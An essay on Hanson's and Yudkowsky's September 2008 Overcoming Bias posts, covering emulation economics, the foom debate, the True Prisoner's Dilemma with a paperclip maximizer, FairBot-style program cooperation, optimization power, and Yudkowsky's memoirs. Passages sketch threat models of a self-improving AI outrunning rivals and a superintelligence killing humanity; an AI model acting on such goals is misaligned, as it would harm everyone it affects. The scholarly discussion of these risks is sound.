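# Overcoming Bias in September 2008: "The True Prisoner's Dilemma" and "The Magnitude of His Own Folly"

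## Overcoming Bias and its two main authors in September 2008

Overcoming Bias began as a group blog about systematic mistakes in people's thinking and how they might correct them. Its subjects included cognitive psychology, statistics, economics and, occasionally, artificial intelligence. Most of the posts were by Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked on designing safe AI at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and several others also wrote for the blog. According to the blog's entry at the Alignment Forum, *Overcoming Bias*, Yudkowsky and other contributors left in 2009 for a new site, LessWrong. His old posts were moved there too, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog.

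Both men expected machines to match human minds eventually, and they shared a vocabulary that needs some explaining. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a machine able to do the full range of intellectual work that humans do. Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's term for a powerful AI whose goals are good for humanity and stay so as it improves itself. The term concerns the machine's goals and behavior rather than how much power it holds, and even Hanson could slip on this. In a November 2008 post he used "friendliness" for the danger that one competitor might dominate all the others. Yudkowsky objected that a mind stronger than every other could still be Friendly, provided it did not go around killing people or telling them what to do, and Hanson reworded the sentence. (The exchange is in the collection that Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, made of their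 posts.)

The Singularity usually means the expected break in history when machines surpass human intelligence. Hanson uses the word for any sudden jump in the rate of economic growth, so he also counts the Industrial Revolution as a singularity. Utility is a number expressing how much an agent prefers an outcome, taking into account everything the agent cares about. In a comment under Yudkowsky (2008), *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, Hanson said that the numbers in a game's payoff table also include everything the players care about, and that students mostly mishear this no matter how often their teachers repeat it.

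### Yudkowsky's month

Yudkowsky posted about once a day. The archive at GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, has thirty posts of his for September 2008. Six are collections of quotations, one announces a conference called the Singularity Summit, and two concern failures of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. The main ones are these:

- 3 September: "The True Prisoner's Dilemma"
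- 4 September: "The Truly Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma"
- 13 September: "Optimization"
- 15 September: "My Childhood Death Spiral"
- 16 September: "My Best and Worst Mistake"
- 17 September: "Raised in Technophilia"
- 18 September: "A Prodigy of Refutation"
- 19 September: "The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth"
- 23 September: "That Tiny Note of Discord"
- 24 September: "Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth"
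- 25 September: "My Naturalistic Awakening"
- 26 September: "The Level Above Mine"
- 30 September: "The Magnitude of His Own Folly"

Yudkowsky's posts from 15 September onward belong to *Coming of Age*, a series of memoirs that continued into October. In them he explains how he came to drop his early plans for AI.

### Hanson's economy of copied minds

Hanson's best-known idea about the future concerns brain emulations, which are computer models of particular people's brains, detailed enough to behave as those people would. No post of his on the subject from September 2008 has turned up, though one may exist. He did write about other subjects that month, and Marginal Revolution (2008), another economics blog, credited his post "Intelligent Design Honesty" for the pointer to an essay by the philosopher Thomas Nagel.

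The nearest post on brain emulation came in October. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had written a 130-page technical report on what emulating a brain would take, which IEET's *Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap Now Available from FHI* (2008) announced on 29 October. Hanson welcomed the report at Overcoming Bias and called emulation "the most likely route to artificial intelligence", for reasons that long predated the report.

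In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) started from a guess about the order in which technologies would arrive. His impression after nine years of AI research was that writing an intelligent program from scratch might be one of the hardest design tasks there is, though he granted that many AI researchers disagreed. If he was right, computers as powerful as a brain could exist well before anyone knew how to make them think. Neuroscientists might meanwhile learn to model the small parts of a brain, such as synapses or single cells, without understanding how the whole is organized. Engineers could then take a brain apart, record the state and connections of every part, and run the result on a computer. Hanson compared this to porting software, because a programmer can move a program to a new machine without understanding it, as long as they understand the language it is written in.

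Once a mind is software, its owner can copy it, and most of Hanson's conclusions follow from that. His example is an uploaded contract lawyer who doesn't care whether there are more people like her. Someone offers to pay for a copy. She would keep her spouse, her paintings and her job, and the copy would start without them. Hanson argued that she might well agree if she thought the copy's life would be worth living, which depends on whether its wages, plus interest on any money it starts with, would cover some minimum standard of living. If wages are comfortably above that minimum, the copy can start in debt and repay the price of its own brain and body.

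Hanson used no symbols here, but the argument goes into them easily. Let *w* be the wage, *m* the lowest income at which she would accept the copy's life, and *L* the price of a brain and body, bought on credit at interest rate *r*. Copying makes sense as long as

*w* − *rL* > *m*.

Every copy is one more contract lawyer looking for work, which pushes *w* down. Copying continues until *w* falls to about *m* + *rL*, and as computers get cheaper, *L* and *w* fall further. Only a few uploads need to think like her, as long as there are too many of them to conspire to keep wages up. Many existing lawyers would lose their work even though the number of lawyers had grown, and a large fraction of the profession would be copies of one person.

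That leaves *m*. Hanson admitted that few people who would make productive uploads would work for bare subsistence, which could keep wages well above it, but he thought selection would remove this obstacle. The people who accept the lowest wages and value life even when it is hard would have the most copies, and lenders would seek them out because they are the most likely to repay. Selection would also change attitudes to death. A copy that ran out of money would have to leave its body, and Hanson expected the minds that spread to be those that found this not much worse than being too drunk to remember a party. He expected the lineages that earn the best return on their investments to win in the long run. They would cut only the spending that did not pay for itself, so they would not become as poor as possible. Wages could fall no further than subsistence, the point at which any further drop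 in living standards would reduce a worker's output so much that it could not afford even the lower standard.

All this requires governments that allow copying and lenders who can enforce their loans. Hanson expected political resistance, and argued that a ban would only delay the change until another country went ahead, when better computers would make it more sudden. He preferred taxing uploads and compensating those who lost out. Total wealth would rise, so a human who owned shares or land could stop working and still get richer. A human with only their labor to sell would be in trouble, and in 1994 he advised readers to diversify.

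The essay gives no growth rate for this economy. Hanson gave one in June 2008 in "Economics Of The Singularity", an article in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. He divided history into eras, each with its own doubling time, which he measured by population for the hunting and farming eras and by world output for the industrial era.

| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the era before |
|---|---|---|
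| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60 times |
| Next era, as Hanson projects it | a week to a month | 60 to 250 times |

The last row does not quite follow from the rest. Fifteen years is about 780 weeks, and dividing that by 250 and by 60 gives about 3 and 13 weeks. The pattern therefore points to an economy that doubles every three weeks to three months, which is slower than the article says but still far faster than any in history. Two well-documented transitions are also a small basis for predicting another. Hanson wrote that it would be foolish to confidently expect every pattern to continue, but that it also seemed foolish to ignore the ones we see. The article's first paragraph says he "expects" a break more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions, but Hanson pointed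 out on his blog that his last draft had said only that a "just as dramatic" break "may" come.

Hanson thought emulations would be the cause, even if no machine was smarter than a human, because they would make labor cheaper. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries. Improving any other single sector cannot do as much for the whole economy, and even radical nanotechnology would only cheapen the capital used in manufacturing, less than 10% of American output. The first emulation might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy of it millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less. Factories could then turn out workers as fast as anyone needed them, which Hanson thought could by itself double or quadruple the growth rate. The cost of a worker would fall as fast as the cost of computing, and faster growth would put more money and users into improving computers.

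Human wages need not fall immediately. Better machines take over some jobs but make the remaining human jobs more valuable, just as the car ruined saddle makers but made the work of designers and machinists more valuable. In Hanson's growth model in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, wages rise with computer productivity at first, then fall if machines come to replace workers more than they help them. Emulations would make this fall abrupt, because a machine with roughly human abilities would become competitive at many jobs at about the same time.

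Arnold Kling, an economist who had argued with Hanson about this in person, thought emulating a brain was impossible. Kling wrote at Econlib (2008) that a brain depends on all the physical experience of its body, and that an emulator that had never lived in his body could not direct it to catch a baseball. This would be a good objection to a brain designed from scratch, but it is weaker against a scan of an adult's brain, which would include whatever practice had left there. Hanson had already agreed in 1994 that an upload without some connection to the world would probably go mad.

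The name "em" was probably not yet in use in September 2008. Hanson used "uploads" in 1994, "whole brain emulation" in June 2008 and "bots" in a post of 22 November 2008. In the comments on that post he suggested "ems" instead, and Yudkowsky accepted it but asked what had been wrong with "uploads". Hanson used "ems" throughout his post of 24 November. No use from before November 2008 has turned up. By the time of his conference talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (Hanson 2012), it was his usual word.

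### Many minds or one

Hanson expected many firms to compete to make emulations, the emulations to compete for work, and nobody to get far enough ahead to rule the rest. Yudkowsky expected a single AI to improve its own design, become better at improving it, and get far ahead of everyone else. In November and December 2008, the two debated this on the blog in a long series of posts that they later collected as a book.

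Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about how long one project could keep a lead. Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed the first computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand professionals in 1968. Engelbart planned to use computer tools to build better ones, and he saw earlier than almost anyone what those tools would look like. His team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that good tools require thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, and that information leaks from the leader to everyone else. For emulations, he could not see how the first successful project would be much more than a year ahead.

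Yudkowsky replied by comparing AI to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. In such a pile, each atom that splits causes an average of *k* others to split. If *k* is 0.9994, the reaction dies away. Fermi's pile reached 1.0006, and its reaction doubled every two minutes. A small change in the design could have such a large effect because the reaction's output fed back into its input. Yudkowsky expected an AI to cross a similar threshold once it could do AI research itself. He admitted that the comparison is inexact, because a self-improving AI has to find a new improvement each time, while a reactor repeats the same step. This difference matters because Hanson's position was that the next improvement is usually harder to find.

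Emulations do not clearly favor Hanson's side, either. Carl Shulman, a guest author in the debate, let *s* be the research already done on emulation design, *h* the hardware a project owns, and *e* the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Research then accumulates at the rate

d*s*/d*t* = *h* · *e*(*s*).

Better designs raise *e*, and a large *h* multiplies the gain. A government that gave its server farms to the leading project might therefore get millions of loyal copies of its best engineers and a rapidly growing lead. Hanson answered that selling emulations at a profit makes a firm rich but no better than its rivals at designing cheaper ones. The equation cannot settle this because the outcome depends on how quickly *e* rises with *s*, and nobody had data on that.

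Yudkowsky did not regard Hanson's emulation scenario as a Singularity. He wrote that emulations were people in silicon and that their economy was more of the same but faster. The two used "foom" to mean an AI's very rapid self-improvement, and Yudkowsky said, "Any sufficiently slow FOOM is indistinguishable from an investment opportunity." Hanson agreed but drew the opposite lesson, that most such bursts would be slow enough to need no special worry about friendliness, and that anyone who thought AI was the exception had to show why.

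Hanson has since given emulations a smaller role in his forecasts. In a later post quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he still expected an economy that doubles every few months or faster, probably within the next few centuries, but said the AI behind it may be emulations or something more alien. His views in 2026 may differ.

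## The True Prisoner's Dilemma

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a game for two players who choose without communicating. Each can cooperate, which helps the other player, or defect, which gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood of the RAND Corporation devised it in 1950, and by 2018 a Google Scholar search for its name returned 49,600 results. In *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, Yudkowsky used the payoffs below, where your payoff comes first in each pair.

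| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| You defect | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Defecting gets you 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 2 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Because defecting is better in both cases, game theorists say it dominates cooperating. The other player has the same payoffs and the same reason to defect, so both end up with 2, although both would have preferred the 3 they could have had by cooperating.

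### Players who care about each other

Teachers usually explain the game with two captured criminals. In Yudkowsky's version, each faces a year in prison, and testifying takes a year off your own sentence but adds two years to your confederate's. Students have to pretend that they don't care what happens to the confederate. Yudkowsky called this "fake" because people cannot become selfish on request, just as jurors cannot forget an outcome when a judge tells them to. He thought humans had evolved a sense of fairness and sympathy by playing the game repeatedly with the same people. Given a choice between serving one year each and going free while a friend serves three, most of us would not really prefer to go free. If so, the years in prison do not measure what we want, so we are playing a different game from the one in the payoff table.

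Some arithmetic shows how much sympathy it takes. Suppose each player values the other's payoff at a fraction *w* of their own. Against a cooperator, cooperating is then worth 3 + 3*w* and defecting is worth 5. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5*w* and defecting is worth 2 + 2*w*. Cooperating is better in both cases as soon as

*w* > 2/3.

The two thresholds are the same because defecting always raises your payoff by 2 and reduces the other player's by 3. At *w* = 0.8, cooperating is worth 5.4 and defecting 5 if the other player cooperates, and 4 and 3.6 if the other player defects. Cooperation is then the dominant move, so both players cooperate and the dilemma disappears. In the prison story, testifying takes one year off your sentence and adds two to your confederate's, so *w* only has to exceed 1/2.

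Players who sympathize with each other can still face the dilemma if the stakes are large enough to offset their sympathy. One reader of the post worked backward from the original payoffs to find what those stakes would have to be. If the players care half as much about each other as about themselves, they still face the original dilemma when a lone defector gains 10 and the victim loses 5. The dilemma is impossible only for players who care equally about both payoffs, because they always agree on which outcome is best.

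### Substance S

Yudkowsky wanted an example in which no normal person would feel any inclination to be fair, so he made the other player a paperclip maximizer, an imagined agent that cares only about how many paperclips exist. Four billion people have a fatal disease that only substance S can cure. Humans can produce it only by working with the paperclip maximizer, which comes from another dimension and can use substance S to make paperclips. Just before the link between the two universes collapses, each side gets one chance either to cooperate by leaving the other's share alone or to seize more for itself, which destroys some of the substance.

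| | The maximizer cooperates | The maximizer defects |
|---|---|---|
| Humans cooperate | 2 billion lives saved, 2 paperclips | No lives saved, 3 paperclips |
| Humans defect | 3 billion lives saved, no paperclips | 1 billion lives saved, 1 paperclip |

The story rules out the usual ways of securing cooperation. The two sides have never met before and will never meet again, so neither has a reputation to protect. The maximizer cares only about paperclips in its own universe, so humans cannot bribe it with paperclips in ours or threaten to destroy them. It also feels no pleasure at gaining paperclips and no pain at betrayal.

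Whatever the maximizer does, defecting saves a billion more people and leaves it with two fewer paperclips. Sympathy alone would make cooperation the better move only if you valued one paperclip above half a billion lives. Yudkowsky chose the numbers to make readers indignant at such a trade, and in this case it seems right to defect even if the other player cooperates.

But the paperclip maximizer is in the same position. Human lives are worth nothing to it, and whatever the humans do, defecting gets it one more paperclip than cooperating. If both sides defect for this reason, they save one billion people and make one paperclip, when they could have saved two billion and made two by cooperating.

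*Being nicer than Clippy* (Carlsmith, 2024) cited the true Prisoner's Dilemma as an example of how Yudkowsky casts the maximizer ("Clippy") as an adversary. Carlsmith argued that a nice agent gives some weight to what other agents want, even if it finds their goals pointless. He imagined a law-abiding group of people who spend their own money on making paperclips, and thought a liberal society should leave them alone. His argument supports a *w* above zero, but it would not change the choice about substance S unless *w* were enormous. Carlsmith mostly had in mind kindness that requires little sacrifice: helping others when doing so is easy, treating them with respect, and not killing them.

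Hanson responded to Yudkowsky's complaint about the prisoners by commenting that payoffs already include everything a player cares about. Yudkowsky replied that this was his point, because students will keep thinking of years or dollars until they see a story in which the numbers are close to utilities. Hanson agreed that substance S made this clearer. He said he would still start an introductory course with the prisoners, because beginners need the simplest and most vivid example, and would get to Yudkowsky's only if he had time.

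They disagreed more about teaching than about game theory, but the meaning of "utility" is a harder problem. In *Iterated prisoner dilemmas*, the philosopher Schwarz uses the term "monetary prisoner dilemma" for a game that has the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma if money measures utility. He points out that on the "revealed preference" account in orthodox economics, an agent's utilities depend on what she is disposed to choose. On a strict version of this account, nobody can cooperate in a true Prisoner's Dilemma, because cooperating would show that the payoffs were different. Yudkowsky's question makes sense only if we can say what a player wants without first knowing what it will do.

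Many readers took the post as an argument for defecting. When one wrote "I agree: Defect!", Yudkowsky answered, "I didn't say I would defect." Another asked whether anyone could trust Yudkowsky with the future of the human race if he might cooperate, and he told that reader to wait for the next day's post.

### A hundred rounds

In *The Truly Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, posted on 4 September, humans and the maximizer play exactly 100 rounds, with millions of lives at stake in each round instead of billions. Repetition usually makes cooperation easier. *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Hofstadter, 1983) describes a tournament in which the political scientist Robert Axelrod had 15 programs play each other 200 times. The shortest entry, Tit for Tat, won by cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's previous move.

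If both players know which round is the last, however, classical game theory implies that they will defect in every round. Round 100 is an ordinary one-shot dilemma, because there is no later round in which to punish a defection, so both players defect. Knowing this, they have no reason to cooperate in round 99 either, and the same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round. Humanity saves 100 million lives, when steady cooperation would have saved 200 million. Yudkowsky asked whether his readers really thought this was the rational way to play.

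Several did not, because they would not be certain of how the maximizer reasons. Suppose there is a probability *p* that it plays Tit for Tat, and that otherwise it always defects. Humans could play Tit for Tat until the last round and then defect. They would save 201 million people if the maximizer plays Tit for Tat and 99 million if it always defects. If they defected throughout, they would save 102 million or 100 million, respectively. Trying to cooperate therefore risks one million lives for a chance to save 99 million more, and is worth it once *p* exceeds 1 in 100.

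Yudkowsky thought these readers were inconsistent, since they accepted defection in a single round but looked for excuses to avoid it over a hundred. He asked what they would say about two superintelligences, neither of which thinks the other might be stupid. One reader pointed out that the argument for defecting once requires only that your choice tells you nothing about the other player's. Backward induction also requires each player to be sure that the other is rational, to be sure that the other is sure of this, and so on. A player who cooperates in round 1 has shown that something in this chain is false, and the other player then has to guess what will happen next. So someone can consistently defect in the single game and cooperate in the long one. Game theorists had argued about this for years, and another reader sent Yudkowsky a list of nine works on it from 1987 to 1999.

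Yudkowsky said in the comments that his position was already settled and applied equally to every round, so it depends on his view of the single game.

### Reasons to cooperate with a stranger

In the single game over substance S, let *q* be the probability that the maximizer cooperates if humans cooperate, and *r* the probability that it cooperates if humans defect. Cooperating saves 2*q* billion people on average. Defecting saves 3*r* + (1 − *r*), or 1 + 2*r* billion. Cooperating is better only if

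*q* − *r* > 1/2.

Anyone who wants to cooperate to save human lives therefore needs a reason to think that the maximizer's choice is closely tied to ours. Under causal decision theory, the standard view in economics, agents should judge an act only by what it would cause. As one of Yudkowsky's readers put it, "humanity's choice doesn't have any causal influence on the paperclip maximizer's choice," so under this theory *q* equals *r* in the single game and humans should defect.

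Hofstadter had argued in 1983 that this overlooks what the players have in common. If a problem has one rational answer, every perfectly rational player will reach it, just as two schoolchildren in different states will both find that 507 divided by 13 is 39. So the players will either all cooperate or all defect, and each is better off if all cooperate. He called people who reason like this superrational. They must be rational, count on the others to be rational, count on the others to count on this, and so on. For such players *q* is 1 and *r* is 0.

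Hofstadter tried this on twenty friends. Each sent him one move, which he played against the moves of the other nineteen for real money. Everyone would get $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected. He expected most to cooperate, but fourteen defected. The defectors got $43 each and the cooperators $15. One defector, Sidney Nagel, had lost sleep looking for a reason to cooperate, but decided that "what I do isn't going to affect what anybody else does". Axelrod, whose tournament had provided evidence for cooperating in repeated games, defected without regret. Some cooperators had reasons unrelated to superrationality, such as not wanting to appear in an international journal as a defector.

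The friends were not the ideal reasoners the theory describes, so the experiment does not refute it. It does show how risky the assumption is among real people, since a defector who had switched to cooperating would have made $18 instead of $43. The argument also has a gap, because a causal decision theorist can agree that all rational players will make the same move but hold that this move is to defect. It would be better if everyone cooperated, but on this view no single player could choose that outcome.

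Yudkowsky based his case on what he called timeless decision theory. Under this theory, a decision is the output of a computation, and an agent should choose as though it were determining that output wherever the computation occurs, including in someone else's prediction of the agent. The standard test is Newcomb's Problem. A very reliable predictor called Omega offers you an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box. Omega has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. Causal decision theorists take both boxes because their choice can't change what is already inside. Timeless decision theorists take only the closed box and usually leave with $1 million.

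Yudkowsky wrote that he would cooperate with the maximizer if he expected it to take one box when he played the role of Omega. Such an agent acts as though his prediction depends on its choice. If he will cooperate only with an agent that he expects to cooperate, it has a reason to cooperate. The maximizer must likewise cooperate only if it expects him to, or he could defect and take the whole gain. Each player therefore has to predict the other well and make its own move depend on the prediction, but they do not need to share any goals.

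Causal decision theorists also have a reply to the million dollars. Omega rewards people for being predictable one-boxers, and the maximizer might do something similar. One reader argued that in such cases the harm comes from others knowing that you are rational, not from rationality itself. Another answered that if you can change what others know about you only by becoming a different kind of agent, then staying as you are harms you. Both may be right, because a causal decision theorist can see good reasons to become a cooperator before anyone makes a prediction and still see no reason to cooperate afterward.

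Even if Yudkowsky's theory is correct, it does not imply that humans should cooperate in his example. Readers pointed out that he could not assume that the maximizer reasons as he does, and that neither side could check anything about a mind in another universe. With so little evidence, it is hard to see how *q* could exceed *r* by more than a half.

### Programs that read each other's code

If the players were programs that could read each other's code, they could check it before choosing. The simplest cooperative program, CliqueBot, cooperates only if the other program's code is identical to its own. Two copies cooperate, but Critch noted in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that adding an irrelevant comment to one makes both defect.

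Yudkowsky and five others found a less fragile way for programs to cooperate at a workshop in Berkeley in April 2013. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers that can also express facts about programs. No one can exploit FairBot as long as those axioms prove only true statements. But it is not obvious what two FairBots do when they meet, since each one's decision seems to require the other's to come first.

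They cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev had first shown in an unpublished draft. Let *A* be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates and *B* the statement that the second does, and write □ for "there is a proof that". If there is a proof of *B*, the first FairBot finds it and cooperates, and the same goes for the second FairBot and *A*. So if there is a proof that both cooperate, then both do cooperate:

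□(*A* and *B*) → (*A* and *B*).

Peano arithmetic can prove this line from the two programs' code. The logician Martin Löb proved in the 1950s that whenever Peano arithmetic can prove that a statement is true if it is provable, it can prove the statement itself. A proof of "*A* and *B*" therefore exists, and both programs find it and cooperate. The two FairBots can be written in different programming languages and do not need to use the same axioms.

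FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, which Barasz and colleagues considered a waste. Their example was someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out. Nobody would infect their friends to repay the virus for not mutating into something worse. They designed PrudentBot to cooperate only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against unconditional cooperators, so it would take all of substance S from a paperclip maximizer that cooperated no matter what.

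These results require a perfectly reliable exchange of code and possibly a huge amount of computation. Barasz and colleagues asked whether the results implied that intelligent, rational agents would cooperate in the one-shot game, and answered "no, not yet". The first FairBot searched through proofs of any length. Critch later showed that a version with a length limit also cooperates with its copy if the limit is high enough. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, lists finding an explicit value for that limit as an open problem. Levine also describes programs that run each other's code instead of looking for proofs. These programs occasionally act without checking, which prevents two of them from simulating each other forever.

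A causal decision theorist can accept all of this. If the other player will read your program, your choice of program affects what that player does. With the payoffs in Yudkowsky's first table, any program that defects against FairBot gets at most 2, while one that cooperates with it gets at most 3. Submitting another FairBot is therefore a best reply even on the causal view. The remaining dispute is whether a player whose code the other side has already read should cooperate when it could somehow defect without the other side having foreseen it.

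Real players usually know something about each other, but not everything. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) complained in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that applications of game theory often ignore this. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) modeled these intermediate cases in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* by giving a program a set of probabilities for what the other program might be, which can range from certainty to no information. In their experiments, the more the programs could learn about each other, the more cooperation was possible in equilibrium, where neither side can gain by switching programs alone. Cooperation also became more common in a simulated population in which successful programs spread. With no information, the players are back in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting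 dominates. Humanity and the maximizer are close to this case because they have never met and cannot inspect each other.

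## Optimization, and the beliefs Yudkowsky gave up between 1996 and 2002

The paperclip maximizer is clever and has no interest in morality. For several years Yudkowsky had not believed that a mind far smarter than ours could be like that. In September 2008 he published an account of intelligence that allows for such minds, followed by memoirs explaining why he had once expected every superintelligence to be good. He adds a year to his name when he means a past self, so Eliezer1997 is the teenage Yudkowsky of 1997.

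### Hitting a small target

*Optimization* (Yudkowsky, 2008) starts with the example of a Toyota Corolla. A Corolla contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms, and almost every arrangement of them isn't a car. Even if you only shuffle the parts of the air conditioner, you nearly always get a worse Corolla. Better cars are possible, but the designers still had to find a tiny target in an enormous space of designs. An optimization process is anything that does this, whether a person, a company or natural selection. Yudkowsky had used the idea in an earlier post, later reprinted in a book as *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*.

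To measure the power of such a process, count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one it achieved, and compare them with all the outcomes that were possible. If there are *n* of the first kind and *N* in total, the power in bits is

log₂(*N*/*n*).

In the post of 13 September, Yudkowsky published a way to measure optimization in bits, which he returned to in October 2008 in "Measuring Optimization Power". Suppose there are 1,000,000 possible outcomes and a process reaches the 1,000th best. A random choice would do at least as well one time in 1,000. Since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, the process has exerted about 10 bits of optimization. Reaching the single best outcome would take about 20 bits, because each extra bit halves the number of outcomes that are good enough.

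The definition also explains how we can predict what a skilled agent will achieve without predicting what it will do. Yudkowsky's example was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. You can be confident that Deep Blue will win a game without knowing which moves it will make. Many different games end in a win, and a strong player reaches one of them whatever you do. With billiard balls, you normally can't tell where they will stop without working out the collisions. Yudkowsky thought it useful to call something an optimizer when we can predict the future better from its goals than from its inner workings. He makes the same point with the chess program Stockfish and the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen in LessWrong's *Optimization* entry, which he last edited in May 2026.

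Hanson objected that if we can attribute any preferences to a system, we can explain whatever it does as successful optimization, although he added that this causes surprisingly little trouble in practice. Yudkowsky replied that the preferences have to help us predict behavior before we see it. We could say that a rock lying still "wants" to lie still, but that tells us nothing new about the rock. Most things we call optimizers also keep the same preferences for much longer than it takes to observe them a few times.

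Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, made a more damaging objection. A tiny target in a huge space is easy to find if results improve steadily as the search gets closer, while a bigger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if such clues are missing or misleading. When another reader suggested converting hard problems into easy ones before comparing them, Legg answered that the conversion would already solve the problem. The number of bits therefore measures how rare a result is, which may have little to do with how hard it was to get.

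The measure also ignores the resources used. Someone who draws 1,000 outcomes at random and keeps the best will typically score about 10 bits without any insight, and one reader pointed out that an exhaustive search beats every other method. In his post, Yudkowsky had already proposed dividing optimization power by the resources used, and he defined intelligence as efficient optimization. Natural selection can make a butterfly, which no engineer can, but he called it stupid by human standards because it needs a global ecosystem and vast stretches of time. He told a reader that, for the same reason, a man who loses his limbs loses power but not intelligence.

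Yudkowsky conceded that nobody can measure optimization exactly outside small, formal problems. But his main purpose was to discuss AI that could help or harm humanity on a global scale, and he did not need exact numbers for that. If a machine wipes out humanity, it doesn't matter whether it was "really intelligent". The formula works with any ranking of outcomes, so a high score is not evidence that the ranking is good.

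### Too much faith in intelligence

In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, the memoir of 15 September, Yudkowsky traces his admiration for intelligence to his parents, who told him experience mattered more. When he questioned Judaism, they said he would understand when he was older. He decided that people who belittled intelligence did not understand it. He says he was careful not to set himself above others and wanted everybody, including himself, to become smarter. He calls what followed a happy death spiral, in which admiring something leads you to believe good things about it that aren't true. At one point he was sure the speed of light would be no obstacle to a superintelligence.

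He learned of the Singularity in 1996 and knew at once that he would spend his life bringing it about. His 1998 mailing-list post, *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, supports this memory. In it he described reading a passage by the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge and thinking, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life." The two accounts differ only in tone, since in 1998 he wrote that his world "was altered" and in 2008 he denied that it had been a thunderbolt.

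When someone asked the young Yudkowsky how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral, he thought the answer was obvious. He had used his intelligence to work out his own ethics, and nobody can explain the Prisoner's Dilemma to a chimpanzee. Both observations are fair, but they suggest only that some kinds of moral thinking require intelligence, not that enough intelligence will produce morality. One of the blog's readers mocked the inference by attributing it to a cow at the moment of slaughter. Yudkowsky replied that jokes like this had led his younger self to associate the objection with bad analogies. Another reader thought the analogy was sound, since humans are much smarter than cows and use their intelligence to eat them.

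On 16 September, Yudkowsky explained that he had also refused to define intelligence. He had seen AI researchers define it as something like logical reasoning, build a crude program that did a little of that, and announce success. He also doubted that any simple mathematics could describe it. He now thought he had been wrong about the mathematics, but the mistake had led him to study neuroanatomy, evolutionary biology and cognitive psychology instead of rushing to build his first bright idea. One reader suspected that he had studied so widely because of his personality, since many intellectuals like reading widely and easily find excuses for it.

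Yudkowsky counted his refusal to define intelligence among both his best and his worst mistakes. It was one of the worst because it allowed him to be vague. Someone who has not defined intelligence can include wisdom and kindness in its meaning without noticing. With the definition of 13 September, he would have had to ask whose ranking of outcomes a superintelligence would use.

His upbringing made it harder for him to worry about technology. In "Raised in Technophilia", he recalled his father saying that if today's system had existed earlier, it would have banned cars to protect the saddle industry. At nine he read Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out*, a reply to writers who predicted famine or wanted to regulate nuclear power out of existence. In the world he grew up in, people who warned about new technology were usually the bad guys. "A Prodigy of Refutation", the next day's post,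 is about his talent for refuting other people's arguments. Each bad objection he defeated made him surer of his own position, when he should have looked for a better objection.

### Eliezer1997's argument

So far he had only an intuition that superintelligence would be moral. He then tried to prove that building one was the right thing to do, and he told this part of the story in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* and the memoir that followed it. The argument went roughly like this:

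1. Either life has a meaning, so that some choices really are right, or it has none.
2. If it has none, all choices are equally good, and this case gives us no reason to choose one over another. We can ignore it.
3. If it has one, a superintelligence will understand it better than we do and will act on it.
4. So building a superintelligence is right if anything is, and we should do it as fast as possible.

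Step 2 looks like ordinary expected utility. Let *p* be the probability that life has a meaning, *U*(*a*) the value of an action *a* if it does, and *c* the value of every action if it does not. The expected value of *a* is *pU*(*a*) + (1 − *p*)*c*. When we compare two actions, *a* and *b*, the last term cancels:

difference = *p*[*U*(*a*) − *U*(*b*)].

The better action is the same for every *p* above zero, so even someone who thinks life is almost certainly meaningless should act as though it had a meaning.

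The algebra is correct, but it has nothing to do with meaninglessness. *c* cancels whether it is zero, as one might expect in a meaningless world, or 27, or minus a million. A world where everything is equally wonderful could also be ignored in the comparison. *c* cancels because nobody's choice makes any difference to the total, and Eliezer1997 had not shown this about a world without cosmic meaning, where people might still prefer to stay alive.

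Suppose we count what they want. Let *G* be the gain from building a superintelligence if life has a meaning, and *L* the loss if it has none and the machine kills everyone. Building it is then worthwhile only if

*pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*.

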